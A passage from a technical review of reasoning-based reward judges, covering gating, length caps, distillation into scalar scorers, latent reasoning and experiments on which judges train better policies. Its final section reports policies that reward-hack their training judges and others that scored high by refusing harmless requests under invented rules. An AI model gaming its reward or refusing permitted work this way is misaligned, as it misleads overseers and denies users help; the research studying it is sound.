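| By uncertainty | 6.6% | 28.9 | 26.3 | 7.65 |
| By uncertainty | 9.0% | 28.9 | 26.3 | 7.63 |
| By uncertainty | 18.3% | 29.8 | 26.5 | 7.71 |
| At random | 6.4% | 26.5 | 25.7 | 7.71 |
| At random | 9.3% | 27.7 | 25.1 | 7.41 |
| At random | 17.5% | 28.5 | 26.0 | 7.45 |

Uncertainty routing scores higher than random routing in every comparison on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval. But the Arena-Hard results have confidence intervals of about ±2 points, so the differences could be noise. Two of the random runs score lower than the run with no judge. No run had DeepSeek-R1 judge every pair, so we don't know how much a perfect gate could have gained.

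The scalar model in this system reads every pair of answers in both orders, which takes 12 passes for four answers. With the lengths in the worked example, it processes about 16,800 tokens per prompt, over five times as many as a scalar model that scores each answer alone.

### Limiting the length of the reasoning

A gate decides whether the judge reasons, but a developer can also limit how much it writes, most simply by capping the number of tokens. The longest judgments use a large share of the tokens, so a cap can save many tokens while truncating only a few judgments. If four judgments would take 600, 900, 1,200 and 6,000 tokens, a cap of 2,048 truncates only the last one but reduces the total by 45 percent.

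A length limit cuts off the longest judgments, which may be the ones where reasoning helps. Chen and colleagues found that a judge trained with a higher limit was more accurate. A truncated judgment also has no verdict, but a gated judge can fall back on the quick verdict it already has.

Token caps also affect training. Wu and colleagues trained their judges with a limit of 4,096 tokens for input and output together. The reward was 1 for a correct verdict, 0 for a wrong one, and −1 for a judgment in the wrong format. A judgment that runs out of tokens before its verdict should therefore earn less than a wrong one, so training should favor judgments that finish within the limit. Even so, a 4-billion-parameter judge trained without the first stage, which used one-token verdicts, often failed to reach a verdict on JudgeBench and scored 55.1 percent there, compared with 69.4 percent when that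 stage was included.

A length penalty subtracts a small amount for every token, so a judgment of length $T$ earns

$$r = r_{\text{correct}} - \lambda T$$

GRPO can make a tiny length penalty as strong as any other reward, because it divides rewards by their standard deviation, the same step that cancelled the consistency bonus of Raychev and colleagues. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.0001 and the judge samples four correct judgments of 600, 800, 1,000 and 1,200 tokens. Their rewards are 0.94, 0.92, 0.90 and 0.88, but the division turns these small differences into advantages of +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. A penalty ten times smaller would give the same advantages.

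When some of the judgments are wrong, the advantages depend mostly on correctness. With two right judgments of 800 and 1,200 tokens and two wrong ones of 600 and 1,000, the advantages are +1.04, +0.96, −0.96 and −1.04. The length penalty therefore acts mostly on comparisons that the judge always gets right, where shorter reasoning should do the least harm. But it keeps shortening the reasoning on those comparisons until the judge starts to make mistakes, so a developer might apply it only above some minimum length.

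### Errors made with confidence

No gate can catch a wrong quick verdict that has high confidence. At CAMEL's default threshold, every verdict that skips reasoning has a stated probability of at least 99.3 percent, but 3.0 percent of these verdicts are wrong on RewardBench, 12.5 percent on RM-Bench and 22.9 percent on JudgeBench. The margin is useful for ranking comparisons by difficulty, but it overstates the probability that a verdict is correct.

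These confident errors make up a quarter of all first-verdict errors on RewardBench, a third on RM-Bench and a fifth on JudgeBench. When Zhu and colleagues forced the judge to reason about them anyway, it corrected 10 of 61 on RewardBench, 385 of 877 on RM-Bench and 8 of 48 on JudgeBench. The 385 corrected on RM-Bench amount to 3.2 percent of the benchmark, so the gate loses a noticeable part of the possible gain there.

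Reasoning corrects CAMEL's choice on a question about the solubility of iron(III) hydroxide. Both answers correctly reach $27s^4 = 1.6\times10^{-39}$, but A gets the fourth root wrong, with $2.4\times10^{-11}$, while B gives the correct $8.8\times10^{-11}$. Without reasoning, CAMEL picks A with a margin of 7.5, or odds of about 1,800 to 1. When it has to reason, it works out the root and switches to B. Reasoning doesn't help on a question about dishes made with dough and cheese, where CAMEL confidently picks a broad list of ideas over actual recipes and its reasoning supports that choice.

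F/S-RM 8B seems to do much better, but partly because its gate sends 61 percent of all comparisons to reasoning. Wu and colleagues count 1,523 errors in the model's quick judgments that reasoning could fix, and the gate sends 1,459 of them, or 95.8 percent. A random gate sending the same share of comparisons would catch about 61 percent of these errors.

The number of fixable errors is uncertain. The breakdown of corrections and new errors given earlier for this judge implies 1,803, which includes 235 more on RewardBench and 45 more on JudgeBench than the other count. The two counts agree on RM-Bench. In the larger count, the quick and reasoned verdicts on RewardBench and JudgeBench are both wrong about as often as they would be if they were unrelated. That is odd for two verdicts by the same model on the same question, but it would make sense if the paper had matched up the wrong verdicts.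 If the smaller count is right, reasoning fixes about 19 percent of verdicts on JudgeBench and spoils about 12 percent, instead of 26 and 18 percent.

In policy training, confident errors could do disproportionate damage. If the policy finds a style that the quick verdict confidently overrates, such as needless refusals or long lists, that style spreads, and the gate never sends the affected comparisons to reasoning. A developer could guard against this by also running reasoning on a small random sample of the confident comparisons. With $p = 0.3$, checking 2 percent of the rest would raise the share of comparisons that get reasoning only to 0.314. That is about 29 extra checks in a step with 2,048 comparisons, enough for the developer to notice within a few dozen steps if confident verdicts are getting worse.

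### Thresholds and a changing policy

Developers usually choose a threshold using fixed data. Zhu and colleagues recommend a small validation set, and Wu and colleagues use averages from the training data. During policy training, the answers come from a model that changes with every step, so the compute used with the gate can be very different from the estimate based on fixed data.

In the experiments with DeepSeek-R1, a gate with a threshold of 1.30 sends 42.5 percent of RewardBench pairs and 44.1 percent of RM-Bench pairs to the reasoning model, but only 9.0 percent of the pairs in policy training. A compute budget based on the benchmarks would have been almost five times what was needed. The share was probably lower during policy training because the policy's answers resembled the scalar model's training data more than the benchmarks did. If the policy later moved away from that data,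 both the share and the compute required could rise.

For gates that use the verdict margin, the share of comparisons sent on for reasoning may also rise because the policy's answers to a prompt often become more alike during training, which should make the quick verdicts less certain. Retraining the judge changes the margins too. CAMEL's margins were smaller after its own training than before, so a threshold set before that training would have sent on more comparisons afterward.

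Reasoning about a fixed share of each batch, such as the least certain 30 percent, instead of every comparison past an uncertainty threshold, keeps compute use steady and predictable. However, a batch of easy comparisons then gets as much reasoning as a batch of hard ones.

### The step still waits for the slow comparisons

A gate reduces the number of long judgments but doesn't shorten any of them. In the earlier example, where a step had 2,048 judgments and one in a thousand reached the token limit, the update had an 87 percent chance of waiting for at least one of these. If a gate sends only 30 percent of the comparisons to the reasoning model, the chance is still 46 percent, and probably higher in practice because the uncertain comparisons take longer.

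The time saved also depends on how many GPUs the judge runs on. On a single H100 at peak speed, judging the whole step with the 8-billion-parameter judge takes 246 seconds without a gate and 111 with one, a 55 percent reduction. Spread over 32 GPUs, it takes about 10.6 seconds without the gate and 7.4 with it, only a 30 percent reduction, even though the gate cuts the judge's output by 70 percent. Each GPU then generates only 19 judgments instead of 64, but fetching the weights for 900 tokens takes over 4 seconds no matter how few judgments there are.

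A developer who wants to shorten the step therefore has to combine the gate with a cap on judgment length. At peak speed on an idle GPU, a cap of 2,048 tokens limits the longest judgment to about 10 seconds instead of 39. If judging already overlaps with generation and finishes first, the gate doesn't shorten the step, but the developer can run the judge on fewer GPUs.

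## Distilling reasoning judges into cheap scorers

Even with a gate, a training step has to wait for the hardest comparisons. Distillation avoids this wait by taking the reasoning out of the training loop. A reasoning judge (the teacher) works through a set of cases in advance, and another model (the student) learns to predict the results in one forward pass. For image rewards, one such student came within a point of its teacher's accuracy, but there is less evidence for text. To label 100,000 pairs, the teacher generates about as much text as it would in 7 training steps if it compared all pairs.

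### Learning from verdicts

The simplest method has three steps:

1. Sample pairs of answers, preferably from the policy that the reward model will train.
2. Have the reasoning judge pick the better answer in each pair.
3. Train a scalar model on these verdicts with the Bradley-Terry loss, as if people had made the choices.

The scalar model then scores each answer alone, so training needs no comparisons at all.

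If the judge votes several times on a pair, the student can learn from the share of votes. Suppose 12 of 16 votes favor answer A, and let $d$ be the student's score for A minus its score for B. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -0.75\,\log\sigma(d) - 0.25\,\log\sigma(-d)$$

which is lowest when $\sigma(d) = 0.75$, or $d = 1.10$. With only the majority verdict as the label, the loss would keep falling as $d$ grew, and training would push the scores apart although a quarter of the votes disagreed. A single random vote per pair gives the same loss on average. On a fixed budget, one vote on each of 16 pairs is therefore often a better use of the judge than 16 votes on one pair, because the student also sees more answers.

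Developers distilled judges into scorers before judges reasoned at length. In Constitutional AI (2022), a language model judged which of two answers was less harmful, using about 16 written principles. Anthropic trained a preference model on those labels and on human labels for helpfulness. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) calls this approach distilled AI feedback when all the preferences come from a model. In direct AI feedback, the language model rates each of the policy's answers from 1 to 10 during training, and the rating is the reward.

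*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) compared training a summarization policy directly on a judge's feedback with training it on a reward model distilled from that feedback. The policies were the same size and differed only in their reward. Human annotators preferred the direct-feedback policy to a supervised baseline 74 percent of the time, and the distilled-feedback policy 68 percent of the time. They also preferred the direct-feedback policy when comparing the two side by side. The judge was a small general-purpose model, so the 6-point gap may not apply to today's reasoning judges. The gap may also include both what the distilled model failed to learn from the judge's labels and errors it made later, when the policy's answers had changed.

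The scalar models of Skywork-Reward-V2 are partly a modern example of label distillation. But F/S-RM didn't label their data, so the one-point gap between the two 8-billion-parameter models doesn't measure how much accuracy is lost through distillation.

### Learning from scores

Scores give the student more information than verdicts because they show how much better one answer is, not just which one is better. With a pointwise judge, the student can learn to predict the average of several scores by minimizing the squared error. It can also learn the judge's whole distribution over the possible scores. *Z-Reward* (Jin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) takes this second approach for judging generated images.

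Their teacher has 27 billion parameters. It reads a prompt $x$ with an image, writes its reasoning $\rho$, and then gives a probability $q_T$ to each score $s$ on a scale from 1 to 5. The student has 9 billion parameters and predicts a distribution $q_S$ without reasoning. Training minimizes the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are the same, and the reward is the student's expected score:

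$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_s q_T(s \mid x, \rho)\,\log\frac{q_T(s \mid x, \rho)}{q_S(s \mid x)}, \qquad r(x) = \sum_s s\; q_S(s \mid x)$$

Suppose the teacher assigns probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 to scores of 3, 4 and 5 for one image, and 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3 for another. The most probable score is 4 for both, but the expected scores are 3.8 and 4.2. The distributions preserve this difference, which the written scores would lose.

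If the teacher's reasoning runs on the same image lead to different distributions, the student minimizes the expected loss by predicting their mean. One forward pass of the student can therefore, in principle, approximate the average of many teacher votes, even if the teacher reasons only once about each training example.

Jin and colleagues measured how often each model agrees with people about which of two images is better:

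| Model | Learned from | Writes reasoning | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27B teacher | Human scores | Yes | 89.6 |
| 27B | Human scores | No | 81.4 |
| 9B | Human scores | No | 74.6 |
| 9B, trained like the teacher | Human scores | Yes | 84.0 |
| 9B, trained on reasoning | Teacher's token probabilities | Yes | 83.1 |
| 9B student | Teacher's score distributions | No | 88.6 |

The student closes 94 percent of the gap between the teacher and the 9-billion-parameter model trained on human scores. It also beats both models of its size that write about 750 tokens before scoring. Jin and colleagues suggest that the small model can't produce strong reasoning by itself, so it does better when it learns only the teacher's conclusions.

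An image takes up about 1,000 tokens. If the teacher reads 1,200 tokens, including the image, and writes 750, it uses about five times as many FLOPs as the student. Its larger size multiplies the compute by 3, and its reasoning multiplies it by only 1.6.

The result may not carry over to text. A model could learn to recognize a visible flaw in an image in one pass, but finding a wrong step in a proof may require working through the proof. The test set is also internal to the company. In addition, some of the teacher's accuracy doesn't come from reasoning, so a student can reproduce that part without any. The teacher's training included losses that adjust the score probabilities directly, and Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the final score sometimes depends only weakly on the written reasoning.

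Distilled scores can also measure something other than overall quality. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking with DistilQwen*, trained two reward models with 7 billion parameters, called DistilQwen-Reward. One predicts how verbose a chain of reasoning is and the other how difficult it is to follow, both as rated by much larger reasoning models. Each prediction $f$ lies between 0 and 1, and the developer picks an acceptable range from $L$ to $H$. The reward is

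$$R = -\big|\,f - \text{clip}(f, L, H)\,\big|$$

where clipping moves $f$ to the nearest value within the range. If the range is 0.3 to 0.6, a chain with a score of 0.5 loses nothing and one with a score of 0.8 loses 0.2. These penalties are added to the usual rewards for a correct answer and the right format.

Cai and colleagues used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter policy on 10,000 mathematics problems. With ordinary GRPO, the policy scored 78.8 percent on 500 MATH problems and 13.3 percent on AIME 2024. Using both students raised these scores to 81.4 and 20.0 percent, though the AIME gain is only two problems out of 30. The verbosity model alone added 0.2 points on MATH and nothing on AIME. These results show that the distilled scores can be useful, but their accuracy is unclear because Cai and colleagues don't report how closely the students agree with their teachers.

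### Learning from the reasoning, then leaving it out

A verdict or a score gives the student the teacher's conclusion without the reasons. The student can learn from the reasons too, as long as it doesn't have to write them when it is in use. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-Head Reasoning Distillation*, do this by giving one language model two output heads. The classification head reads the model's internal state at the last input token and predicts the answer. The reasoning head is the model's ordinary text output, and in training it learns to predict a text made up of the input, the teacher's reasoning and the correct answer. The total loss is a weighted sum:

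$$\mathcal{L} = \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}$$

The classification head has no access to the reasoning, because the reasoning comes after the input and each token draws only on earlier ones. But both heads share the rest of the network, so learning to predict the reasoning can improve the internal state that the classification head uses. After training, the developer drops the reasoning head, and the model classifies each input in one pass.

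Xu, Zhou and colleagues tested this on seven tasks from SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, with reasoning from Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| Model | Classifier alone | With reasoning in training | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.29 | 87.52 | 1.43% |
| Qwen3 8B | 86.09 | 87.23 | 1.32% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 77.34 | 81.57 | 5.47% |
| Qwen3 4B | 84.50 | 85.05 | 0.65% |

Both 8-billion-parameter students score higher than Gemini, which averages 86.40 with reasoning and no task-specific training. But their classifiers nearly matched Gemini before they learned from any reasoning. More than half of the 3-billion-parameter model's gain comes from one task about cause and effect, where its score rose from 72.2 to 89.2. Each result is from a single run, so the smallest gains could be noise.

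The controls give better evidence that the content of the reasoning matters. When the 8-billion-parameter Llama was trained to predict the text without the reasoning, it averaged 85.99, slightly less than the plain classifier. With mismatched reasoning, taken from other examples, its average fell to 82.54. The smaller Llama gained about one point from training on the text without reasoning and another three from adding the matching reasoning, but with mismatched reasoning it fell to 65.06.

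The students handle 96 to 142 times as many inputs per second as the same models writing out their reasoning. The advantage would probably be smaller for a reward model, because most SuperGLUE inputs are short and writing the reasoning makes up nearly all the work, whereas a judge has to read two full answers. In the worked example with 8-billion-parameter models and a full batch, the ratio was between four and five.

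Choosing the better response in a preference pair is also a two-class classification problem, so a developer could replace the classification head with a reward head and use a judge's reasoning as the training text. With 1,600 tokens of input and 900 of reasoning, each training example would take about 1.6 times as much compute as one without reasoning. Xu, Zhou and colleagues tested only classification, so it is uncertain whether the gains would hold for a reward model, or when a policy is trained against that model and can exploit its weaknesses.

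### Whether reasoning training improves the quick verdict

If learning to reason improved a judge's one-token verdict, developers could train a reasoning judge and then turn the reasoning off, without training a separate student. As a test, the table gives the accuracy of one-token verdicts from two of the judges described earlier, before and after reinforcement learning on reasoned judgments.

| Judge | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
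|---|---|---|---|
| F/S-RM 4B | 86.0 → 85.9 | 77.8 → 77.7 | 66.9 → 67.0 |
| F/S-RM 8B | 87.8 → 87.5 | 80.1 → 80.2 | 64.4 → 65.1 |
| CAMEL 14B | 90.6 → 90.5 | 72.7 → 74.8 | 64.8 → 65.2 |

In F/S-RM, no score changed by more than 0.7 points. CAMEL's score on RM-Bench rose by 2.1 points, but the two versions used different instructions, which could explain some of the gain.

The much larger rise on RM-Bench in CAMEL's ablation, from 72.7 to 83.5 percent, isn't a benefit of reasoning training, because it belongs to the version that Zhu and colleagues trained to give only a verdict. (Qwen3, the base model, also has a thinking mode in which it reasons before any requested output, and the score counts as a one-token result only if that mode was off. It probably was, because asking the same model to reason raised its JudgeBench score by 11 points.)

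The lack of transfer makes sense, because neither training method rewards the quick verdict. By contrast, *Dual-Head Reasoning Distillation* trains the classification head on the correct answers while the network learns the reasoning. A developer who wants a better quick verdict should therefore train it directly, for example on the judge's own reasoned verdicts, which are more accurate than the quick ones.

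Wu and colleagues found that first training F/S-RM 8B to give quick verdicts made it more accurate when it later used reasoning. Its accuracy rose by 4.3 points on RewardBench, 4.8 on RM-Bench and 1.7 on JudgeBench.

### Reasoning in hidden states

Instead of giving up reasoning entirely, a judge can do it in fewer steps. A language model normally picks one token at each step and feeds that token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it, back in as the next input. LatentGRM, a judge by Yuan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging in Latent Space*, feeds back a weighted mixture of the most probable tokens' embeddings:

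$$z_i = \sum_{w \in \text{top-}K} p_i(w)\, e(w)$$

where $e(w)$ is the embedding of token $w$ and the probabilities $p_i(w)$ are rescaled to sum to 1. The mixture can hold more information than any single token, so one such state can replace several words.

Training starts from written assessments that check each answer against a list of criteria. An encoder compresses each run of about eight tokens into one state, preferably ending the run where a sentence or criterion ends, and a decoder learns to reconstruct the rest of the assessment from the states so far. The judge then learns to generate the states itself and give its verdict after the last one. Adding random noise to the probabilities produces different chains of states, so verdicts from several chains can still be combined by voting.

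Yuan and colleagues compared LatentGRM with a judge that writes out its assessments, training both from the same 8-billion-parameter base on the same 35,612 examples. With five votes each, LatentGRM averages 69.0 percent over eight benchmark sections and the text judge averages 68.1 percent. The lead comes entirely from the section that tests whether an answer stays on topic, and both average 66.3 percent on the other seven.

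On RewardBench's chat section, LatentGRM takes about 74 steps per judgment, compared with 660 for a written judgment. With five votes per case on eight GPUs, the section took 88 seconds instead of 540. Across four sections, LatentGRM was 6.1 to 7.0 times as fast. This speedup is smaller than the ninefold reduction in steps because both judges have to read the same input. Five LatentGRM votes take fewer steps than one written judgment and score 4 points higher on average. The reduction in FLOPs is much smaller. In the worked example, replacing 900 written tokens with 100 states would cut total FLOPs by only 32 percent.

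The states seem to carry part of the judgment. Yuan and colleagues changed one criterion to favor a particular answer, which shifted the judge's verdict toward that answer. When they restored the original criteria but supplied the states generated under the changed ones, about 60 percent of the shift in log-odds remained.

Both judges in the comparison learned only by imitating written assessments. Zhu and colleagues found that reasoning adds little to a judge that has had no reinforcement learning, so matching such a text judge is a fairly easy test. A developer also can't read the states directly. Yuan and colleagues trained a separate model to turn them back into text, and it recovers nearly all the teacher's findings on which criteria an answer meets. But they measured this on states made from the teacher's text, and the judge's own states may be harder to decode.

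The similarly named *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (2026) uses "latent" in its statistical sense, for a variable that the training data don't contain. Its model writes out reasoning $z$, and a scalar model then reads the reasoning along with the input. The two train together to make the recorded preferences probable:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_z p_\theta(z \mid x)\, p_\varphi(y \mid x, z)$$

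This may produce reasoning that is more useful to the scorer, but the model still has to write it.

### When the labels pay for themselves

Label distillation saves compute if it takes less than running the reasoning judge at every step of policy training. If each reasoned judgment takes 900 tokens, labeling 100,000 pairs takes 90 million. In the earlier example with 128 prompts and 16 answers each, the judge generates that many tokens in about 7 training steps if it compares all pairs, or about 49 with the circular scheme.

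The table includes the compute for training the student and scoring with it during the run, which a count of written tokens leaves out. The estimates are for 8-billion-parameter models, one pass through the 100,000 pairs, and H100s running at peak speed with full batches.

| Measure | Labelling | Training the student | Break-even, all pairs | Break-even, circular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens written | 90 million | 0 | 7 steps | 49 steps |
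| GPU-seconds | 12,000 | 7,800 | 11 steps | 90 steps |
| FLOPs | 4.0 × 10¹⁸ | 7.7 × 10¹⁸ | 20 steps | 210 steps |

Training the student takes almost twice as many FLOPs as labelling the data. If 100,000 labels were enough, distillation would still break even on compute within the roughly 30 steps NVIDIA used for its all-pairs stage.

That number is the weakest part of the calculation. In the comparison by Song and colleagues, a scalar model trained on 21,000 pairs scored about six points below the reasoning judges, and the scalar models that nearly match such judges were trained on millions of pairs. Labelling 26 million pairs this way would require generating 23 billion tokens, about the same number as 1,700 steps of all-pairs judging or 12,700 steps of circular judging. Few developers would do that for a single run, but they could reuse the same student across many runs.

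A student model built for one training run may need far fewer labels than a general reward model, because it only has to judge one policy's answers to one set of prompts. Starting from an existing scalar model should reduce the number of labels further.

### A fixed student and a moving policy

The main objection to distillation is that the student learns from answers collected before policy training, while the policy keeps changing. The student may have learned to favor longer answers because they were usually preferred in the original pairs. Once the policy produces longer answers because they earn more reward, length no longer indicates quality, but the student still rewards it. A reasoning judge that evaluates the new answers is more likely to detect this problem, although it can also have its own biases.

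A developer can respond by relabelling periodically during the run. The judge compares pairs of the policy's recent answers, and the student trains on the new verdicts along with some of the old ones. The policy has already written these answers, so the only extra work is judging and retraining. If an update raises or lowers all the student's scores by the same amount, it does no harm in GRPO.

Suppose the judge labels 5,000 new pairs every 50 steps and the student trains on them once. Over those 50 steps, the judge writes 4.5 million tokens, about 5 percent of the number needed for circular judging and less than 1 percent of the number needed to compare all pairs. The reduction in FLOPs is again smaller, with judging, retraining and the student's scoring together using about 46 percent of the FLOPs of circular judging, or 6 percent of those for all pairs. Most of these FLOPs go to the student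 reading every answer, which it would have to do even without relabelling.

These intervals are only examples, because the right one depends on how quickly the policy changes. A developer could find it by checking how often the student agrees with the judge on recent answers, and relabeling when agreement clearly drops. With 1,000 pairs, an agreement rate of 80 percent has a standard error of 1.3 points, and the check requires generating about half as much text as one step of circular judging.

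Relabelling keeps the student close to the judge, but it can't correct the judge's mistakes. If the policy finds a kind of answer that the judge overrates, each round of new labels trains the student to overrate it too. The judge may also be less reliable on answers unlike those it was trained on, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, warns that such a shift can distort what the policy learns.

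## Whether costlier judging yields better trained policies

Evidence is mixed on whether reasoning judges train better policies than judges that give a verdict without reasoning. In one study from 2026, the non-reasoning judges trained the better policy in seven of eight comparisons. In another, every policy trained with non-reasoning judges ended up reward hacking, while policies trained with the larger reasoning judges scored high, but did so by refusing harmless requests and inventing rules that forbade them. In both studies, the judges that trained the higher-scoring policies had the same format as the reference judge, the separate model that rated the policies.

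### Why accuracy doesn't settle the question

Benchmarks measure how often a judge picks the better of two fixed answers. In training, the policy generates the answers and adapts to the judge's mistakes, so two equally accurate judges can train very different policies. Suppose two judges each get 20 of 100 pairs wrong. If the first judge's errors are unrelated to length, they favor longer and shorter answers about equally often, and their effects on length mostly cancel. If the second judge's errors all favor the longer answer, they consistently push the policy toward longer answers.

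Raychev and colleagues work out the effect of a single error in online DPO, where the judge picks the better of two answers. Let $\Delta$ measure how far the policy $\pi_\theta$ has moved toward the better answer $y^+$ and away from the worse answer $y^-$, compared with its starting version $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\Delta = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}$$

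The loss is $-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)$ if the judge picks the right answer and $-\log\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$ if it picks the wrong one, where the constant $\beta$ controls how closely the policy stays to its starting version. The two losses differ by $\beta\Delta$, so an error changes the update by $\beta$ times the gradient of $\Delta$. That gradient depends on the two answers, so some errors do more harm than others, even though each lowers accuracy by the same amount. Raychev and colleagues offer this only as a possible explanation for their results, because they didn't save the data needed to test it.

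### Short stories and one-token judges

The experiments use creative writing, where no program can check an answer. The reference judge is a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories to pick the story that got more votes. It gives its verdict without reasoning and agrees with the votes on 79 percent of held-out pairs. It then labeled about 22,000 pairs for training smaller judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. At each size, one judge learned to give only a verdict and another learned to reason first. The verdict is a few tokens in a fixed format, so the first kind is nearly a one-token judge. The reasoning judge was more accurate on held-out pairs at every size.

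Raychev and colleagues then trained policies in eight combinations of policy size and judge size, once with each kind of judge. The runs lasted about 460 steps, with 192 prompts per step and two stories per prompt. Every 10 steps, they saved a snapshot of the policy's stories, and they later used the reference judge's comparisons to compute Elo ratings for the snapshots. The table compares each pair of policies at their best snapshots and shows the Elo lead of the one trained with the one-token judge.

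| Policy | Judge | Lead with one-token judge (Elo) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | 302 | 158 to 573 |

The average lead is 126 points, which corresponds to winning 67 percent of comparisons. Among the 4-billion-parameter policies, the one trained with the 14-billion-parameter one-token judge did best, with a peak of 1,719 points. The best policy of this size trained with a reasoning judge reached 1,507, using an 8-billion-parameter judge. The one trained with the 14-billion-parameter reasoning judge reached only 1,451.

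Policies trained with reasoning judges also lost an average of 130 points between their peak and the end of the run, compared with 60 for the others, so the average gap at the end was nearly 200 points. In a run with a 4-billion-parameter policy and a reasoning judge of the same size, the training judge's rating of the policy rose from 1,808 to 1,972 between steps 320 and 460, while the reference judge's rating fell from 803 to 501. The two ratings use separate scales, but a rise in the training judge's rating alongside a fall in the reference judge's is typical of reward hacking.

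With the same judge, an 8-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 130, while policies with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters were still near their best when training ended. Larger policies may start exploiting a judge's weaknesses sooner, but these runs are not enough to confirm this.

More training made the reasoning judge more accurate, though it didn't always lead to a better policy. A 4-billion-parameter judge was right on 79.2 percent of held-out pairs after 250 steps of its own training and on 82.3 percent after 300 steps, but the 250-step version trained the better policy.

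### How far to trust the one-token judges' lead

The one-token judges used supervised fine-tuning and the reasoning judges used GRPO, so the training method, rather than reasoning, may explain the difference. In the CAMEL experiments described earlier, switching a one-token judge from supervised training to GRPO raised its RM-Bench score by more than 10 points.

Raychev and colleagues also didn't match the compute of the two kinds of judge. This probably understates the one-token judges' lead, because they need less compute at any given size. With equal FLOPs, they could have been larger, and larger one-token judges trained better policies. Doubling a one-token judge's size went with a gain of about 136 points across the eight combinations. The 14-billion-parameter one-token judge uses no more FLOPs than the 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge if the reasoning judge writes at least three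 quarters as many tokens as it reads.

The dependence on a single reference judge is a bigger problem. As a check, Raychev and colleagues had a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model compare the best snapshots from two of the combinations. It rated the one-token judge's policy better in 42 of 80 comparisons, or 52.5 percent, with a 95 percent interval of 42 to 63 percent. They rightly call this inconclusive.

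The check is more informative about the size of the lead. With 4-billion-parameter judges, the Elo gap of 135 predicts that the one-token judge's policy should win 69 percent of comparisons, but it won 17 of 40. With 14-billion-parameter judges, the gap of 269 predicts 82 percent, but it won 25 of 40. Across both sizes, the ratings predict about 60 wins out of 80, well above the upper end of the interval. Much of the lead seems to come from the reference judge's particular preferences.

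The stories also suggest this. When the policy and the one-token judge both had 4 billion parameters, 94 percent of the stories from the policy's best snapshot began with the same line. The reference judge compares two stories at a time, so it can't detect that a policy keeps writing the same opening.

### General instructions and reasoning judges

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found the opposite ranking in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. Their reference judge is gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, which scores each answer from 0 to 9. They used its scores on a wide range of instructions to train Qwen3 judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on about 164,000 examples. The one-token judges learned only the scores. The reasoning judges first learned to imitate the reference judge's reasoning and were then trained with GRPO, which mainly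 taught them to finish their judgments in the right format.

Liu and colleagues then used the judges to train three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters, running GRPO for up to 1,200 steps. With one-token judges, the training judge's score kept climbing, in most runs to the maximum of 9, while the reference judge's score rose at first and then collapsed. Larger judges led to a higher peak and a later collapse, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge didn't prevent it. Penalizing the policy for drifting from its original version didn't prevent the collapse either, at any of the four strengths they tried.

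When policies were trained with reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, their scores from the reference judge rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then rapidly. The 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning judge was too weak to produce this pattern. Policies trained with it reached a higher peak score than those trained with a one-token judge of the same size, but their scores also declined afterward.

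The table shows how closely each judge agreed with the reference judge on fixed answers (100 is perfect and 0 is chance) and what happened in policy training.

| Judge | Agreement | Policies, according to the reference judge |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, one token | 87.8 | Reward hacking |
| 14B, one token, with written criteria | 89.7 | Reward hacking |
| 4B, reasoning, GRPO only | 85.1 | Reward hacking |
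| 8B, reasoning, GRPO only | 86.0 | Reward hacking |
| 4B, reasoning, imitation then GRPO | 85.9 | High scores |
| 8B, reasoning, imitation then GRPO | 89.3 | High scores |

How often a judge agrees with the reference judge on fixed answers doesn't predict how good its trained policies will be. The one-token judge that reads criteria written by the reference judge for each prompt has the highest agreement, but its policies still learned to hack the reward. The two 4-billion-parameter reasoning judges differ by less than a point in agreement but trained very different policies.

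The successful judges had all learned from the reference judge's reasoning. Reasoning judges trained only with GRPO had to find their own way of reasoning, and the policies trained with them ended up much like those of the one-token judges. Using a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as a reasoning judge without further training brought only limited improvement.

The amount of reasoning mattered too. Liu and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter judges on shorter reasoning from the same reference judge. Judgments averaged 43 tokens at low effort, 200 at medium and 982 at high. Low effort led to more severe reward hacking than medium effort, and medium effort gave weaker policies on average than high effort. So a developer couldn't have saved compute by cutting the reasoning to a few sentences and still achieved this result.

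Compute doesn't explain why the reasoning judges did better. If the 4-billion-parameter judge also writes about 982 tokens, it uses fewer FLOPs than the 14-billion-parameter one-token judge whenever the input is longer than about 390 tokens. The instructions and an ordinary answer would usually exceed that. The reasoning judges take much more GPU time, however. Liu and colleagues ran them on 32 A100 GPUs for about 120 hours, or about 3,840 GPU-hours of judging in one run. They used the same number of GPUs to train the policy.

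### How the policies earned their high scores

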